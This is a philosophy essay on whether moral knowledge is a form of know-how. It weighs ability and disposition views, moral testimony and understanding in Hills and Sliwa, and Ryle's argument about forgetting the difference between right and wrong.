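The intentional-ability view is stricter than the ability view, because people can try to do something and succeed without doing it intentionally, as when a man defuses a bomb by happening to pick the right wire. Habgood-Coote notes in *Knowledge-How, Abilities, and Questions* that most anti-intellectualists avoid the plain ability view. Setiya, for example, takes knowledge-how to be the ability to carry out one's intentions. For now, "behaving well" can mean doing what a good person would do, whatever one's reasons.

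### Teachers who can't do it themselves

Both ability views imply that someone who can't do something doesn't know how to do it. Bengson and Moffett (2011), in *Nonpropositional Intellectualism*, object with the example of Pat, who has taught skiing for twenty years. Pat has never managed certain complicated stunts, but many of his students do them well, and some have won international medals. Bengson, Moffett and Jennifer Wright described him to 190 people. Barker (2024) reports in *Knowing How and Being Able* that 81 per cent judged that Pat knows how to do the stunts but can't do them.

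Joan is in a similar position. She trains volunteers to sit with dying people, and her volunteers are excellent. She has never been able to do it herself, because after a minute or two she starts to cry and the patient has to look after her. It seems natural to say that Joan knows how to sit with the dying.

Noë's distinction suggests the reply that Pat and Joan know only how these things are done. Bengson and Moffett answer by comparing Pat with Albert, an unathletic scientist who knows which muscles a skier must contract. They think Albert knows only how one does the stunts, whereas Pat knows how to do them, because Pat's knowledge is the kind that could guide someone in doing them on purpose. Barker objects that Albert's knowledge could guide someone too, so by this test he also knows how to do the stunts. She suspects that Pat seems to know more for two bad reasons. One is that Pat would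 probably come closer to doing the stunts if he tried, which is a fact about his abilities. The other is that he can teach them, which Ryle rightly distinguished from knowing how to do them oneself.

Joan does seem to know something that a psychologist who had only timed the pauses in four hundred bedside conversations would not. When a volunteer describes his afternoon, she can tell that he answered the patient's question too quickly. Her case shows that sitting with the dying takes several abilities, and that she has the judgement but lacks the composure. Since that judgement is itself an ability, her case doesn't show that know-how can exist without any ability.

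In an earlier paper, *Know-how and concept possession* (2007), Bengson and Moffett argue that some knowledge-how requires the corresponding ability and some doesn't. They find nothing wrong with saying that Irina, a figure skater, knows how to do a quintuple salchow (a jump with five turns in the air) but is unable to do one. It does sound wrong to say that she knows how to add but is unable to. They say this is because knowing how to add requires a reasonable grasp of what addition is, which someone who always gets sums wrong lacks.

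If they are right, the objection from Pat applies to some kinds of moral know-how more than others. Telling right from wrong in particular cases seems similar to adding. It would be very odd to say that Clara knows how to tell when a friend needs to hear the truth but has never been able to tell. Breaking the news gently seems more like the jump, since it takes a steady voice as well as a grasp of what gentleness is.

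Bengson and Moffett also argue that Irina couldn't practise a jump unless she already knew how to do it. The argument is less convincing in ethics, because a man can say without contradiction that he doesn't know how to apologise and is practising on his brother.

Ryle describes a good adviser who doesn't know how to behave. Unlike Pat, such an adviser may be able to behave well. Suppose Victor gives his friends very good advice about their marriages but is sarcastic to his own wife nearly every evening. When his employer comes to dinner, he is considerate to his wife throughout the meal. Victor is able to treat her well, and he does so intentionally when it suits him. Both ability views therefore imply, contrary to Ryle, that he knows how to behave. He would resemble Pat only if he couldn't stop being sarcastic even in front of his employer.

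### Losing the power to act

Stanley and Williamson's example of a pianist who has lost her arms is meant to show that know-how can outlast ability. A similar example can be given for moral know-how. Rosa has had a stroke and can't move or speak. Her grandson is convinced that she fell ill because he quarrelled with her that morning. Rosa knows how to help him. If she could speak, she would ask him what he thought the quarrel had done, let him answer, and then remind him that they had quarrelled about his shoes most mornings for two years.

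Defenders of the ability views can answer that Rosa still has the ability and lacks only the chance to use it. Barker explains the distinction with a pastry chef who has run out of butter. He can't make laminated dough this afternoon, but he still has the general ability to make it. If surgeons gave the pianist new hands that worked like the old ones, she could play again because she had kept her general ability. Similarly, if Rosa's speech came back, she could comfort her grandson that same day.

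Barker goes further and argues that everyone in the debate, including intellectualists, should accept that knowing how to do something entails being able to do it. Her argument against the pianist example is roughly as follows.

1. According to Stanley and Williamson, the pianist knows how to play only if she knows, of some way of playing, that it is a way for her to play.
2. If this means a way for her to play as she is now, without hands, there isn't one, so she doesn't know how to play.
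3. If it means a way for her to play in normal circumstances, with hands, then she may well know one. But it is a way for her to play in those circumstances only if she has the general ability to play like that.
4. So either she doesn't know how to play or she is able to, in the general sense.

This seems right about the pianist and Rosa, but less clearly right about people who have never succeeded. Barker says that if only arthritis stops Pat from doing the stunts, and he knows a way he could do them without it, then he has the general ability too. One might say the same of Joan and treat her tears as an obstacle like arthritis. Or one might say that staying calm is part of being able to sit with the dying, so Joan lacks the ability. The distinction between general ability and opportunity doesn't settle which is right. If "normal circumstances" can exclude whatever gets in someone's way,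 then saying that know-how entails ability means only that someone who knows how would succeed if nothing prevented her.

Philosophers also disagree about what destroys an ability. Bengson and Moffett grant that someone who is drunk, asleep or temporarily injured keeps her abilities, but they think chronic paralysis takes them away. Snowdon notes that in ordinary speech we can truly say both that a brilliant violinist with a broken arm can play the Brahms concerto and that he can't. A counterexample to the ability view therefore needs someone who knows how to do something but can't do it in any sense, and such cases are hard to find.

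Hawley requires only that a person would succeed if she tried in suitable circumstances. Ludușan (2020), in *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Counterfactual Success*, defends this view against Bengson and Moffett. Glick (2012), in *Abilities and Know-How Attributions*, also defends a qualified version of the ability view, mainly by considering what people learn when they learn to do something. Considering this helps distinguish Rosa, who has nothing to learn, from Joan, who may still have to learn how to stay calm.

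### Being able without knowing how

Barker doesn't think her conclusion helps anti-intellectualists, since an intellectualist can agree that anyone who knows how to do something is able to do it. She thinks the important question is whether ability is enough for know-how. Hawley's example of Susie, who can annoy Joe but is wrong about what annoys him, suggests that it isn't.

Derek is Susie's kinder counterpart. He visits every new widow in his street and believes that his advice about probate comforts them. They barely listen to it, but they are comforted by the ten minutes he spends grumbling about the parking. The grumbling is tactless, but it makes them feel for the first time in weeks that somebody is treating them as a neighbour and not as a widow. Derek comforts people whenever he tries, so he is able to comfort them, but it would be surprising to hear that he knows how. If he read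 that one shouldn't complain about trivial things to the bereaved, he would stop, and have no idea why his visits no longer helped.

Bengson and Moffett give a stranger example about a skater, also called Irina. She is a novice with a false belief about how to do a salchow. She also has a neurological condition, unknown to her, that changes both her movements and her sense of them. As a result, whenever she tries to do a salchow in her mistaken way, she does it correctly. In a survey, most people judged that she is able to do the jump but doesn't know how to. Later researchers found that the answers changed radically when they made it clear whether Irina is aware of her ability, so this result is less secure than it looked.

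Someone might have a similar condition in ethics. Suppose a colonel believes that grieving people need a sharp talking-to, and he visits bereaved families to give them one. His voice always fails after the first few words. The families think he is too moved to speak, and he stays to do the washing-up because he is embarrassed. He has helped every family he has visited, but he doesn't know how to help the bereaved, and his beliefs about what they need are badly wrong.

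Ability is also not enough for know-how when it is only a kind of strength. Snowdon observes that a man who can do fifty press-ups doesn't know how to do something other people don't; he is just stronger. Similarly, some people can sit through an evening of insults from a confused parent because very little upsets them. They behave well, and may be easier to live with than people who have learnt patience, but it would be odd to credit them with knowledge for it.

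The intentional-ability view is supposed to exclude Susie and Derek, but whether it does depends on whether Derek comforts the widows intentionally. He means to comfort them and succeeds every time, which is a reason to think he does so intentionally. If he doesn't, the obvious explanation is that he doesn't know what he is doing that comforts them. But then the view correctly excludes Derek only because he doesn't know a certain truth, and an intellectualist will say that this truth is what people with know-how know.

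An anti-intellectualist can accept some of this. In the volume that contains Bengson and Moffett's chapter, Berit Brogaard describes a state that combines a bodily ability to do something with correct information about how to do it. She argues that someone can be in this state without having any beliefs on the matter. On this account, small children and animals can have know-how, but Derek doesn't know how to comfort widows, because his information is wrong. Brogaard counts the state as a kind of knowledge of truths, however, so her suggestion amends intellectualism more than it defends the ability view.

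Habgood-Coote proposes a compromise that suits moral cases well. He takes knowing how to do something to be an ability to answer the question of how to do it "on the fly". The person must be able to produce answers that are detailed enough for the situation, and to do so in practice, while she acts, not just in a classroom. She needn't be able to put them into words. Mary has this ability if she can find out how to deal with each child she meets. Derek, the colonel and the psychologist with the recordings lack it, but the swindler may have it to an extraordinary degree.

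### Skills that work both ways

Aristotle remarks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that in a craft, someone who goes wrong willingly is preferable to someone who does so unwillingly, but that the reverse is true of the virtues and of practical wisdom, meaning good judgement about how to act and live. A Latin teacher who writes a wrong ending on the board to see who is awake knows more Latin than a pupil who makes the same mistake by accident. But a woman who hurts her sister's feelings on purpose isn't kinder than one who does it without noticing.

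The reason seems to be that a skill can be used for opposite ends. Aristotle's example in the *Metaphysics* is medicine, which enables a doctor to produce disease as well as health, so his desire or choice has to determine which he produces. Plato had already seen that this makes it awkward to think of goodness as a skill. In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates argues from the examples of runners and archers that whoever does wrong willingly, if there is such a person, must be the good man. Hippias can't accept this conclusion, and Socrates admits that he can't either.

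For eight months, the swindler behaves more honestly than anyone Mr Ellis has ever met. He goes back to the shop when the girl gives them too much change. He admits that he forgot to post a letter, and he refuses when Mr Ellis offers to lend him money for his car. In the ninth month, he gets control of Mr Ellis's savings and disappears. He knows how an honest person behaves and can intentionally behave like one, so both ability views imply that he knows how to behave honestly.

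One may object that the swindler never behaved honestly at all. An honest man returns the change because it isn't his, and the swindler returned it because Mr Ellis was watching. This is true, and it suggests that behaving well includes acting for the right reasons. The swindler may be able to act for those reasons but never have wanted to, in which case he has the ability even on this stricter understanding of "behaving well". Or he may be unable to, because he doesn't care whose money it is. In that case the ability to behave honestly isn't much like a skill, since it requires caring about something, as the ability to swim or speak Latin does not.

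Ryle's later account of knowledge leads to the same difficulty. In *The Concept of Mind* he called "know" a capacity verb, meaning that someone who knows can get things right, and "believe" a tendency verb. Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, quotes Ryle's example of a skater who knows that the ice is thin. Ryle says that she will act accordingly if she also cares whether it is thin. That seems obviously correct about ice, and if moral knowledge is also a capacity of this sort, the swindler may have it and simply not care. But Ryle's 1940 tests for properly knowing a moral principle, regular action and guilt, are tests of a tendency, and the swindler fails them.

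Moral know-how could still be an ability, despite Aristotle's remark. A woman who knows exactly which sentence will hurt her sister probably also knows which would comfort her. But the remark does show that being good at this isn't the same as being wise or kind, so someone who identifies moral knowledge with practical wisdom can't accept either ability view.

### Tending to behave well

On the disposition view, the swindler doesn't know how to behave honestly. He is disposed to return change in front of Mr Ellis but not to leave the savings alone, where honesty matters most. This view fits how people use "she knows how to treat people" as praise. They would withdraw the praise if they found out that she treats people well only when she wants something.

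The view has more trouble with good people who are unwell. Nina is the friend everyone rings in a crisis. One winter she becomes severely depressed, and when her neighbour's brother dies in February, she doesn't answer the phone or visit. She knows what she would say to the neighbour, and lies awake thinking about it. By April she has recovered, so she visits him and says it. She didn't learn how to comfort people between February and April, so presumably she knew how all along.

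A defender of the disposition view can say that depression blocked Nina's disposition without destroying it. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if it falls. This is a good reply if the depression lasts one winter, but it becomes less believable the longer the depression lasts, because a glass that survived every fall, with or without foam, wouldn't be fragile.

Fear can also stop people from doing what they know how to do. Snowdon imagines a woman at the top of a burning building who sees that the only way out is along a narrow ledge, but is too terrified to climb onto it. He thinks she knows how to escape. Similarly, suppose Owen watches his manager humiliate a trainee in front of the whole office. He sees that asking the manager to take a telephone call would stop it and spare the trainee a scene, but he is too frightened to speak. If every manager frightens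 him this much, he isn't disposed to intervene, but he may understand how to do it better than a braver colleague who would start shouting.

Weakness of will is harder still for the disposition view, because it may be permanent. Gordon's father lives in a care home twenty minutes away. Gordon believes that he ought to visit on Sundays, but on most Sundays for six years he has found a reason not to. When he does go, at Christmas, he brings photographs, doesn't correct his father about dates, and leaves before the old man is tired. Gordon plainly knows how to be a good son for an afternoon. One could say that he has a disposition to behave well when he visits, but he lacks the tendency to visit. On the disposition view, this has to count as not knowing how to treat his father, though most people wouldn't describe it that way.

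A person may also have the disposition without the understanding. Hugh's school drilled him thoroughly in good manners. He stands up for visitors, writes letters of condolence within the week, apologises when he bumps into people, and never repeats gossip. He does all this without thinking, and couldn't say what any of it is for. When a friend tells him in confidence that she is planning to kill herself, he tells no one, because he doesn't understand why people keep confidences and so doesn't see that he should break this one.

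The disposition view can deny that Hugh knows how to behave, because he was never disposed to behave well, only to do certain things that usually amount to it. As Habgood-Coote points out, even Ryle contrasted knowing how with doing something from habit. But suppose that no friend ever tells Hugh anything like this, and that his school happened to prepare him for every situation he will actually meet. He then behaves well all his life. Anyone who still denies that he knows how to behave has to say either that he would go wrong in some situation that never arises, or that he doesn't grasp why his conduct is right. The first answer makes his ignorance depend on a case that might be very remote. The second is more natural, but it adds understanding to the disposition, and an intellectualist will ask whether that understanding is knowledge of truths.

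Unlike the two ability views, the disposition view makes motivation part of moral know-how. Each kind of view seems to capture part of what people mean by "knows how to behave". A mother who tells her misbehaving son in a restaurant that he knows how to behave means that he is able to behave well. But a ward sister who writes in a reference that a nurse knows how to behave with frightened patients means that the nurse does behave well with them. If the nurse could be gentle but seldom took the trouble, the reference would be misleading.

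## Moral testimony and moral understanding

One positive argument that moral knowledge is partly an ability starts from what people can learn by being told. If Bill knows that Hannah's bicycle has a flat tyre and tells her, she normally comes to know it too. Philosophers call this knowledge by testimony. But if he tells her how to ride the bicycle, she won't come to know how to ride it, however carefully he explains. Poston (2016), in *Know How to Transmit Knowledge?*, uses this difference to argue against intellectualism, roughly as follows.

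1. People can easily pass on knowledge of truths by telling, including knowledge of who, where and when.
2. People can't easily pass on knowledge-how by telling.
3. So knowledge-how is not a kind of knowledge-that.

J. Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard give a similar example. David, an expert guitarist, describes to Roger every finger movement in his special riff. Roger then knows that this is the way to play it, but he doesn't know how to play it.

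Cath, in *Intellectualism and Testimony*, replies that Bill never had the knowledge that Hannah needs. He relies on Stanley's distinction between what someone could do in her present physical state and what she could do after training. Bill knows a way he can ride now. Hannah has never practised, so she can't ride that way now, and Bill therefore can't know that she can or pass that knowledge on. He can truthfully tell her that she could ride that way after training, or that people ought to ride that way, but neither of these is the knowledge she needs.

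Cath's reply also explains why people can sometimes learn how to do something by being told. Bill can teach Hannah how to open a door by telling her to enter 4359 and pull the handle up. She can already press buttons and pull handles, so this was a way for her to open the door even before he told her about it. Poston suggests that in a similar case, about tying a fisherman's knot, the hearer learns only how one ought to tie it. This is hard to believe in Hannah's case, since she will walk up to the door and open it.

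The reply works less well for the swimmer who has forgotten how she swims. Telling her what she is physically able to do doesn't teach her to swim. An intellectualist who falls back on practical modes of presentation can say that people can't pass these on by telling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a witness who saw a murder with someone who only heard about it from the prosecutor. The witness's knowledge is still knowledge of a truth, even though she can't pass on by telling what she got by seeing.

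Being told how to do something is enough to let a person do it in some moral cases, as with opening the door, but not in others, as with riding the bicycle. A colleague can tell Leo to use the dead girl's name, and he can do it that afternoon. But Teresa may not be able to tell Martin how to judge when a widower is ready to talk, and even if she can, he won't be able to do it when she has finished. Poston and Cath agree that the cases differ in this way and disagree only about why.

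None of this is about knowing right from wrong. Bill can easily tell Hannah how she ought to ride, and a friend can just as easily tell her that she ought to visit her uncle. So if there is something wrong with learning moral truths from other people, the problem isn't that those truths are hard to communicate.

### Taking a friend's word for it

Sliwa describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If Eleanor had asked the same friend when the last train left, nobody would have found it odd. But many philosophers feel that an adult shouldn't settle a moral question in this way.

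Someone who thinks that moral knowledge is know-how can explain this by saying that the friend has learnt to judge moral questions but can't pass that ability on to Eleanor in a sentence. Eleanor has learnt her friend's verdict without getting any better at judging moral questions herself.

This describes what Eleanor lacks but doesn't explain why she ought to have it. People rely on other people's know-how all the time. Cath admits that he can't ride a bicycle, and nobody thinks less of him for it. A woman who can't mend her boiler is sensible to call a plumber.

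The explanation also applies to cases in which trusting someone seems right. In *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, Chamberlain (2024) recalls a former prisoner who said it was a real injustice that he and his fellow prisoners had gone so long without boiled eggs. Chamberlain believed him. Like Eleanor's friend, the prisoner passed on only a verdict, and he didn't make anyone better at judging prison diets. If that were the defect in Eleanor's case, Chamberlain's trust in the prisoner would be defective too.

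*Moral Testimony* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) suggests that trusting others is odd when we could work out the answer equally well ourselves. A man may reasonably trust Sally about whether a remark was sexist, because she has experienced more sexism and will be better at spotting it. Eleanor's friend has no such advantage over her. This seems to be part of the explanation, but it isn't odd for Eleanor to ask her friend about the train, even though she could look it up just as well herself.

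*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) lists several other explanations. There may be no moral knowledge, or nobody may be able to transmit it by testimony. Either would make the prisoner's word as useless as the friend's. It might also be that people should use their own moral understanding, or that relying on others is bad for their character. The last two explanations are more promising because they concern what sort of person Eleanor is. In an earlier paper, quoted in Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, Hills says that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" and doesn't merely have access to one.

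There is good reason to want Eleanor to understand moral questions for herself, even if we don't want her to memorise timetables. Moral questions come up at moments when nobody is there to ask, and she often won't notice them unless she can see what matters. She also owes other people reasons. If she stops cooking meat for her children and they ask why, "my friend says it's wrong" is a poor answer.

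It doesn't follow that Eleanor should ignore her friend. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2013) argues that Hills's view may show that relying on moral testimony is less than ideal, but not that it is bad, or that one would understand more by disregarding it. This seems right. If Eleanor has good reason to trust her friend and has to order dinner in five minutes, she should skip the lamb and think about it tomorrow, though it would be a mistake never to think about it.

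A conversation need not leave Eleanor dependent on her friend, either. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes cases where the hearer mainly defers from cases where speaker and hearer cooperate, and argues that cooperative testimony can be a source of moral understanding. Eleanor might ask what is so bad about farms, object that animals eat each other, and see what is wrong with her objection, all while still learning from what her friend said.

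### What Eleanor can't do

Suppose the friend, Mary, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Suppose also that this is true, and that Eleanor believes both the reason and the conclusion. According to Hills, Eleanor may still not understand why eating meat is wrong, because understanding why requires a set of abilities. Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding*, quotes six of these abilities from Hills, and Eleanor might do badly at nearly all of them.

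1. **Following somebody else's explanation.** Eleanor can do this. Mary's sentence is short and she knows what all the words mean.
2. **Giving the explanation in her own words.** Her brother asks what is wrong with a pork chop, and she says that farming is cruel. When he asks what farmers do that is cruel, she tells him to ask Mary.
3. **Drawing the conclusion from the reason.** If Mary had only described how farmers keep pigs, Eleanor would have felt sorry for the pigs and gone on eating bacon.
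4. **Drawing a similar conclusion from a similar reason.** She reads about hens that can't spread their wings, and doesn't wonder about her omelette.
5. **Finding the reason when she has only the conclusion.** If Mary had said only that eating meat was wrong, Eleanor might have thought of cholesterol.
6. **Finding a similar reason for a similar conclusion.** A neighbour says that nobody should buy a puppy from a certain breeder, and Eleanor supposes that he charges too much.

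Eleanor can also apply the judgement too broadly. When her aunt offers her venison from a wild deer, she refuses because farming is cruel. That reason doesn't apply to a wild deer, though a different one might.

Hills thinks that no amount of knowledge-that guarantees these abilities. Someone can learn from a book that Tibbles is a cat, that Tibbles is a mammal, and that Tibbles is a mammal because she is a cat, without being able to make the connection on their own. Similarly, Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong, that farming is cruel, and that eating meat is wrong because farming is cruel, but she can't use that connection.

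### Whether understanding is just more knowledge

The obvious reply is that Eleanor doesn't know enough, since she knows one reason and Mary knows a great many. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, argues that understanding why an act is wrong is knowing why it is wrong. On this view, someone who fully understands also knows why slightly different acts are wrong or permissible, and why the differences matter.

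It matters how Eleanor gets the rest. If Mary told her about eggs, then leather, then puppies, Eleanor would know much more, but she might still have to ask Mary about goose-down pillows. Riaz could answer, probably correctly, that Eleanor still doesn't know why the differences between these cases matter. But if knowing this must include being able to judge the pillows, then Hills is right that Eleanor needs that ability, even if she is wrong to deny that understanding is knowledge.

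In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa also rejects Hills's view that moral understanding is something other than moral knowledge. She still considers it an ability, namely the ability to know right from wrong. She argues that Hills's conception of moral understanding is too narrow to account for, among other things, the importance of personal experience.

Suppose a healthy man can explain well why doctors shouldn't talk about a patient in front of him as if he weren't there, and why social workers shouldn't do this to their clients. He then spends two weeks in hospital. Afterwards he notices when a waiter asks a blind woman's husband what she would like, which he would have missed before. His understanding seems to have improved, although he could already give the explanation. Hills can fairly reply that he now draws the conclusion in more cases, so her fourth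 ability covers the improvement, but this reply makes explaining look less important than noticing.

Clara is a clearer test. She saw that somebody had to tell Tom about his novel but couldn't say what principle required it. She would do badly at giving explanations, so on Hills's account she doesn't understand why somebody had to tell him. On Sliwa's account she has moral understanding, at least of matters like this, because she can know what is right. *Idealization in Moral Understanding* notes that for Sliwa even a gut feeling of wrongness can be an instance of moral understanding. But Sliwa requires knowledge, so a prejudiced man's discomfort about trusting a foreigner doesn't count.

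Both seem to have identified a real ability. Clara can tell what is right, but she would struggle to answer if Tom asked why she had spoiled his week. Someone else might answer him well but never have noticed that there was anything to tell. Each has an ability in moral judgment that the other lacks, and both abilities can be called moral understanding without much harm.

### Whether these abilities are know-how

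Sullivan accepts that understanding why something is so involves abilities, but denies that it is know-how. She distinguishes several senses of "ability". In one sense, a beginner who makes a vase by tinkering with clay was able to make it simply because she did, even though she succeeded by luck. In a more interesting sense, an ability is a disposition to succeed reliably, and there are three kinds of such dispositions.

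| Kind of ability | What the person can reliably do | Sullivan's sort of example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Form true beliefs without intending to | Seeing that a traffic light is red |
| Judgmental | Form true beliefs by judging | A detective deciding which sources to trust |
| Embodied | Handle physical things to perform a task | Centring clay on a potter's wheel |

Ordinary knowledge of truths already involves functional and judgmental abilities. Even the detective's impressive ability gives him knowledge that a witness is telling the truth. Sullivan argues that all six of Hills's abilities are either functional or judgmental. Following an explanation only takes understanding sentences, explaining is answering a question, and drawing a conclusion is judging. She thinks handling similar cases isn't an extra ability either, because anyone who knows something must be able to get it right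 in slightly different circumstances.

The last step doesn't work for Eleanor. If farmers had been kind to their animals, Mary would have told her so, and Eleanor would have believed that instead. Her belief is reliable because Mary is reliable, but that doesn't mean she can sensibly judge whether eating eggs is wrong without asking Mary. Sullivan says that understanding comes in degrees, so Sullivan could count Eleanor as understanding a little. But Mary would still have an ability that Eleanor lacks, and that ability requires more than the reliability Eleanor's knowledge already has.

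Sullivan also uses "know-how" more narrowly than Ryle did. She connects it with embodied abilities, whereas Ryle included knowing how to argue and how to decide scientific questions. Mary's ability to judge new cases counts as know-how by his standard, so Sullivan's argument doesn't rule out that moral understanding is know-how in Ryle's sense.

It does show that having these abilities doesn't ensure that one can do anything outside one's head. As Sullivan says, a person may understand why a potter has to centre the clay before raising the walls of a vase, but be unable to make one. Likewise, Eleanor might acquire all six abilities and explain the case against eating meat better than Mary does, but still eat it.

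### Acting well and working well

Julia Annas offers a more ambitious argument. In *Moral Knowledge as Practical Knowledge* (2001), she draws on the ancient philosophers and warns that their answers will seem naive to anyone who reads them with modern assumptions about knowledge. She has long defended an ancient comparison between virtue and skill. According to Stichter (2007), she wrote in 1995 that its appeal rests on the idea that acting well is like working well.

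1. An expert in a practical skill has real knowledge. She has learnt it, she has a grasp of her whole field, and she can explain what she does.
2. Acting well is like working well.
3. So a virtuous person also has real knowledge, and it is practical knowledge.

Annas's view differs from Ryle's because her expert can give reasons for what she does, which makes her closer to Hills's Mary than to a cook who can't explain how he makes his sauce. One might doubt that every expert can explain herself, but the comparison between acting well and working well is a weaker part of Annas's view. Aristotle pointed out in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a craftsman's product can be good whatever his state when he made it. A chair is no worse if the joiner made it to spite his brother, but a man who visits his sick aunt to spite his brother isn't acting generously, even if he does everything a generous nephew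 would do.

A defender of Annas could reply that virtue is an unusual skill, whose exercise includes acting for the right reasons. That may be true, but a comparison with ordinary skills couldn't show it. Stichter doubts that a skill model of virtue will succeed if it rests on Socrates' account of virtue, as Annas's does, and thinks Aristotle offers a better basis.

### Wiggins and the ship's pilot

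David Wiggins, in "Practical Knowledge: Knowing How To and Knowing That" (2012), also starts from Aristotle. Clarke's *Wiggins on Practical Knowledge* (2016) reconstructs Wiggins's argument as a dilemma. If somebody tries to state what practically wise people know in rules of the form "It is always right, in such circumstances, to do such an act," Wiggins thinks that each rule will have outrageous counterexamples, however long it becomes. For example, "It is always right to return what one has borrowed" is false if one has borrowed a rope and its owner now wants to hang himself.

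Adding "other things being equal" makes the rule true, but only somebody who already shares the wise person's outlook can tell when other things are equal, so nobody could acquire the outlook from the rule. Wiggins concludes that part of what wise people know is irreducibly practical, and he extends this to know-how in general. An experienced ship's pilot can advise a novice about coming into harbour when the wind is from the north and the tide is going out, but he can't spell out everything involved. A retiring senior partner can't write a manual from which his successor could run the family firm.

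Clarke answers that intellectualists don't have to accept either demand. They claim that the pilot knows, of some way of bringing in a ship, that it is a way of doing so. This can be true even if that way would fail in a storm, so the first half of the dilemma doesn't refute their claim. They also don't have to state a truth from which a novice could learn. Clarke thinks that anyone who requires this confuses the claim that knowledge-how is knowledge of a truth with the doctrine that skilled people consider truths before they act.

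The first answer works better for ships than for morals. People who ask how they should treat a friend want to know what is right for this friend, not a way of treating friends that is sometimes right. A person who knows how to treat people must be able to find this out again and again. Clarke himself says that describing an ethical outlook is a different task from analysing know-how, so Wiggins may be right about the ethical outlook and wrong about know-how.

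Clarke's second answer is more damaging. It targets Wiggins's weakest premise, that if a wise person's knowledge were knowledge of truths, someone could state it in a way that would let an outsider learn it. A wise woman may know a truth about each case when she meets it without ever having known a general rule that covers them all. Still, something has to explain why she keeps finding these truths when other people don't, and an ability to judge is the natural candidate.

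### Judging and acting

Wiggins's examples are about people who act, but his argument depends mostly on how they judge. Suppose the senior partner had always known whom to promote and whom to dismiss, but had been too timid to dismiss anybody. He would find his manual just as hard to write. The difficulty of stating what he knows is therefore no evidence that his knowledge included an ability to act.

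Hills's argument provides the best reason to think that moral knowledge includes an ability to judge. In her example, Eleanor has the right belief and the right reason, but she still lacks something people normally expect of someone who knows right from wrong. Sliwa and Riaz dispute Hills's description of what Eleanor lacks, but neither gives a reason to think she doesn't need it.

Poston's argument does concern acting, and it is hard to deny that Martin will need abilities that Teresa can't give him by talking. But the swindler has those abilities too, so Martin's need for them doesn't by itself show that they are moral knowledge. Annas's comparison would show this if acting well were enough like working well. However, an expert joiner can leave a chair unfinished and still be an expert, while a kind person probably can't leave a friend in trouble and still be kind.

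## Why one cannot forget the difference between right and wrong

A man can say that he learnt his Latin verbs at school and has forgotten them, or that he used to know how to tie a bowline. But if a friend catches him reading her letters and asks whether he knows the difference between right and wrong, he can't sensibly answer that he learnt it once but has forgotten. Ryle asked why not in *On forgetting the difference between right and wrong* (1958), and his answer led him to say that moral knowledge is neither knowledge of truths nor knowing how to do something.

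Doyle (2020) explains in *Remembering what is right* that Ryle rejected the idea that people don't forget the difference between right and wrong simply because they have to use it nearly every day. Daily use would make forgetting it unlikely, but Ryle's example of someone who claims to have forgotten it is absurd. People also use their own names every day, yet if a man woke up in hospital and said he had forgotten his name, the nurses would be worried but would understand what he meant.

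Ryle took the puzzle from Aristotle, but Dougherty points out that they were asking different questions. Aristotle wanted to know why virtuous people tend to stay virtuous, which is a question about psychology. Ryle wanted to know why it makes no sense to say that one has forgotten what one once knew about right and wrong. Constant practice might well answer Aristotle's question. If so, a hermit who had met nobody for thirty years might lose his virtue through lack of practice, as he might lose his French. But it would be as odd for him as for anyone else to say that he had forgotten the difference between right and wrong.

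### Ryle's answer

Ryle's reasoning was roughly as follows.

1. What people forget is facts and techniques.
2. Knowing the difference between right and wrong is more than having facts and techniques, because it includes caring about the difference.
3. People can stop caring, but to stop caring is not to forget anything.
4. So someone who no longer knows the difference has not forgotten it.

Ryle argued that people can learn something other than facts and techniques. A tennis or music teacher, he remarked, may teach a pupil to enjoy the thing as well as to do it. Suppose Kate and her brother had the same piano teacher. He plays better than she does, but it bores him, and she loves Schubert. Kate seems to have learnt something that her brother didn't, though it is neither a fact about Schubert nor a better way of fingering a scale. A critic will say that Kate gained knowledge only by learning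 to play, and that coming to love the music was something else. Ryle replied that this assumes what is in dispute, that whatever people learn must be either information or a technique.

Kate's brother shows that someone can know how to play without caring. Ryle thought that knowing right from wrong was different, and Doyle quotes his comparison with educated taste. Ryle said it seems incongruous for someone to know good wine or poetry from bad without caring more for the good. He found it similarly incongruous for someone to know he had done wrong and not be at all ashamed. The comparison may weaken Ryle's case, because a wine merchant who is sick of all wine after forty years in the trade may still pick the better bottle every time. His customers would certainly say that he knows good wine from bad.

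The claim that ceasing to care isn't forgetting is more persuasive. *'An Inculcated Caring'* highlights Ryle's contrast between losing equipment and changing as a person. Someone whose Latin has gone rusty has lost some equipment. But a shopkeeper who once lay awake over a small lie to a customer, and now tells three a day without a thought, has become a somewhat different person. Ordinary speech is a little looser than Ryle allowed, since a widower may say that he has forgotten how to enjoy a holiday. Ryle could reply, probably rightly, that this is a figure of speech.

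*‘An Inculcated Caring’* reads Ryle as claiming that moral knowledge, or at least an important part of it, is a third kind of knowledge that can't be reduced to knowing-how or knowing-that. This corrects his earlier view that moral knowledge is knowing how to behave. It also lets him say what is missing in the swindler, who could behave honestly for eight months when it benefited him. The swindler knows how to behave honestly and no doubt knows the facts as well, but he doesn't care, so in Ryle's new sense he doesn't know the difference between right and wrong.

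### Caring and still forgetting

McGrath (2015), in *Forgetting the difference between right and wrong*, criticises Ryle's solution and several others before defending her own. She argues, and Dougherty agrees, that Ryle's conclusion doesn't follow, because if caring is only one part of moral knowledge, a person might go on caring and forget the rest. For example, knowing one's neighbours well may include being fond of them, which isn't something people forget, but they can still forget their neighbours' names.

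Suppose that after a head injury Irene is as anxious as ever to do the right thing, but has to ask what it is. She asks a nurse whether she may read the letters on the next bed, and whether it matters that their owner is asleep. When the nurse says she mustn't read them, Irene thanks her and puts them back. This would be a very strange condition, but if Irene said she had forgotten whether such things are wrong, we would understand her.

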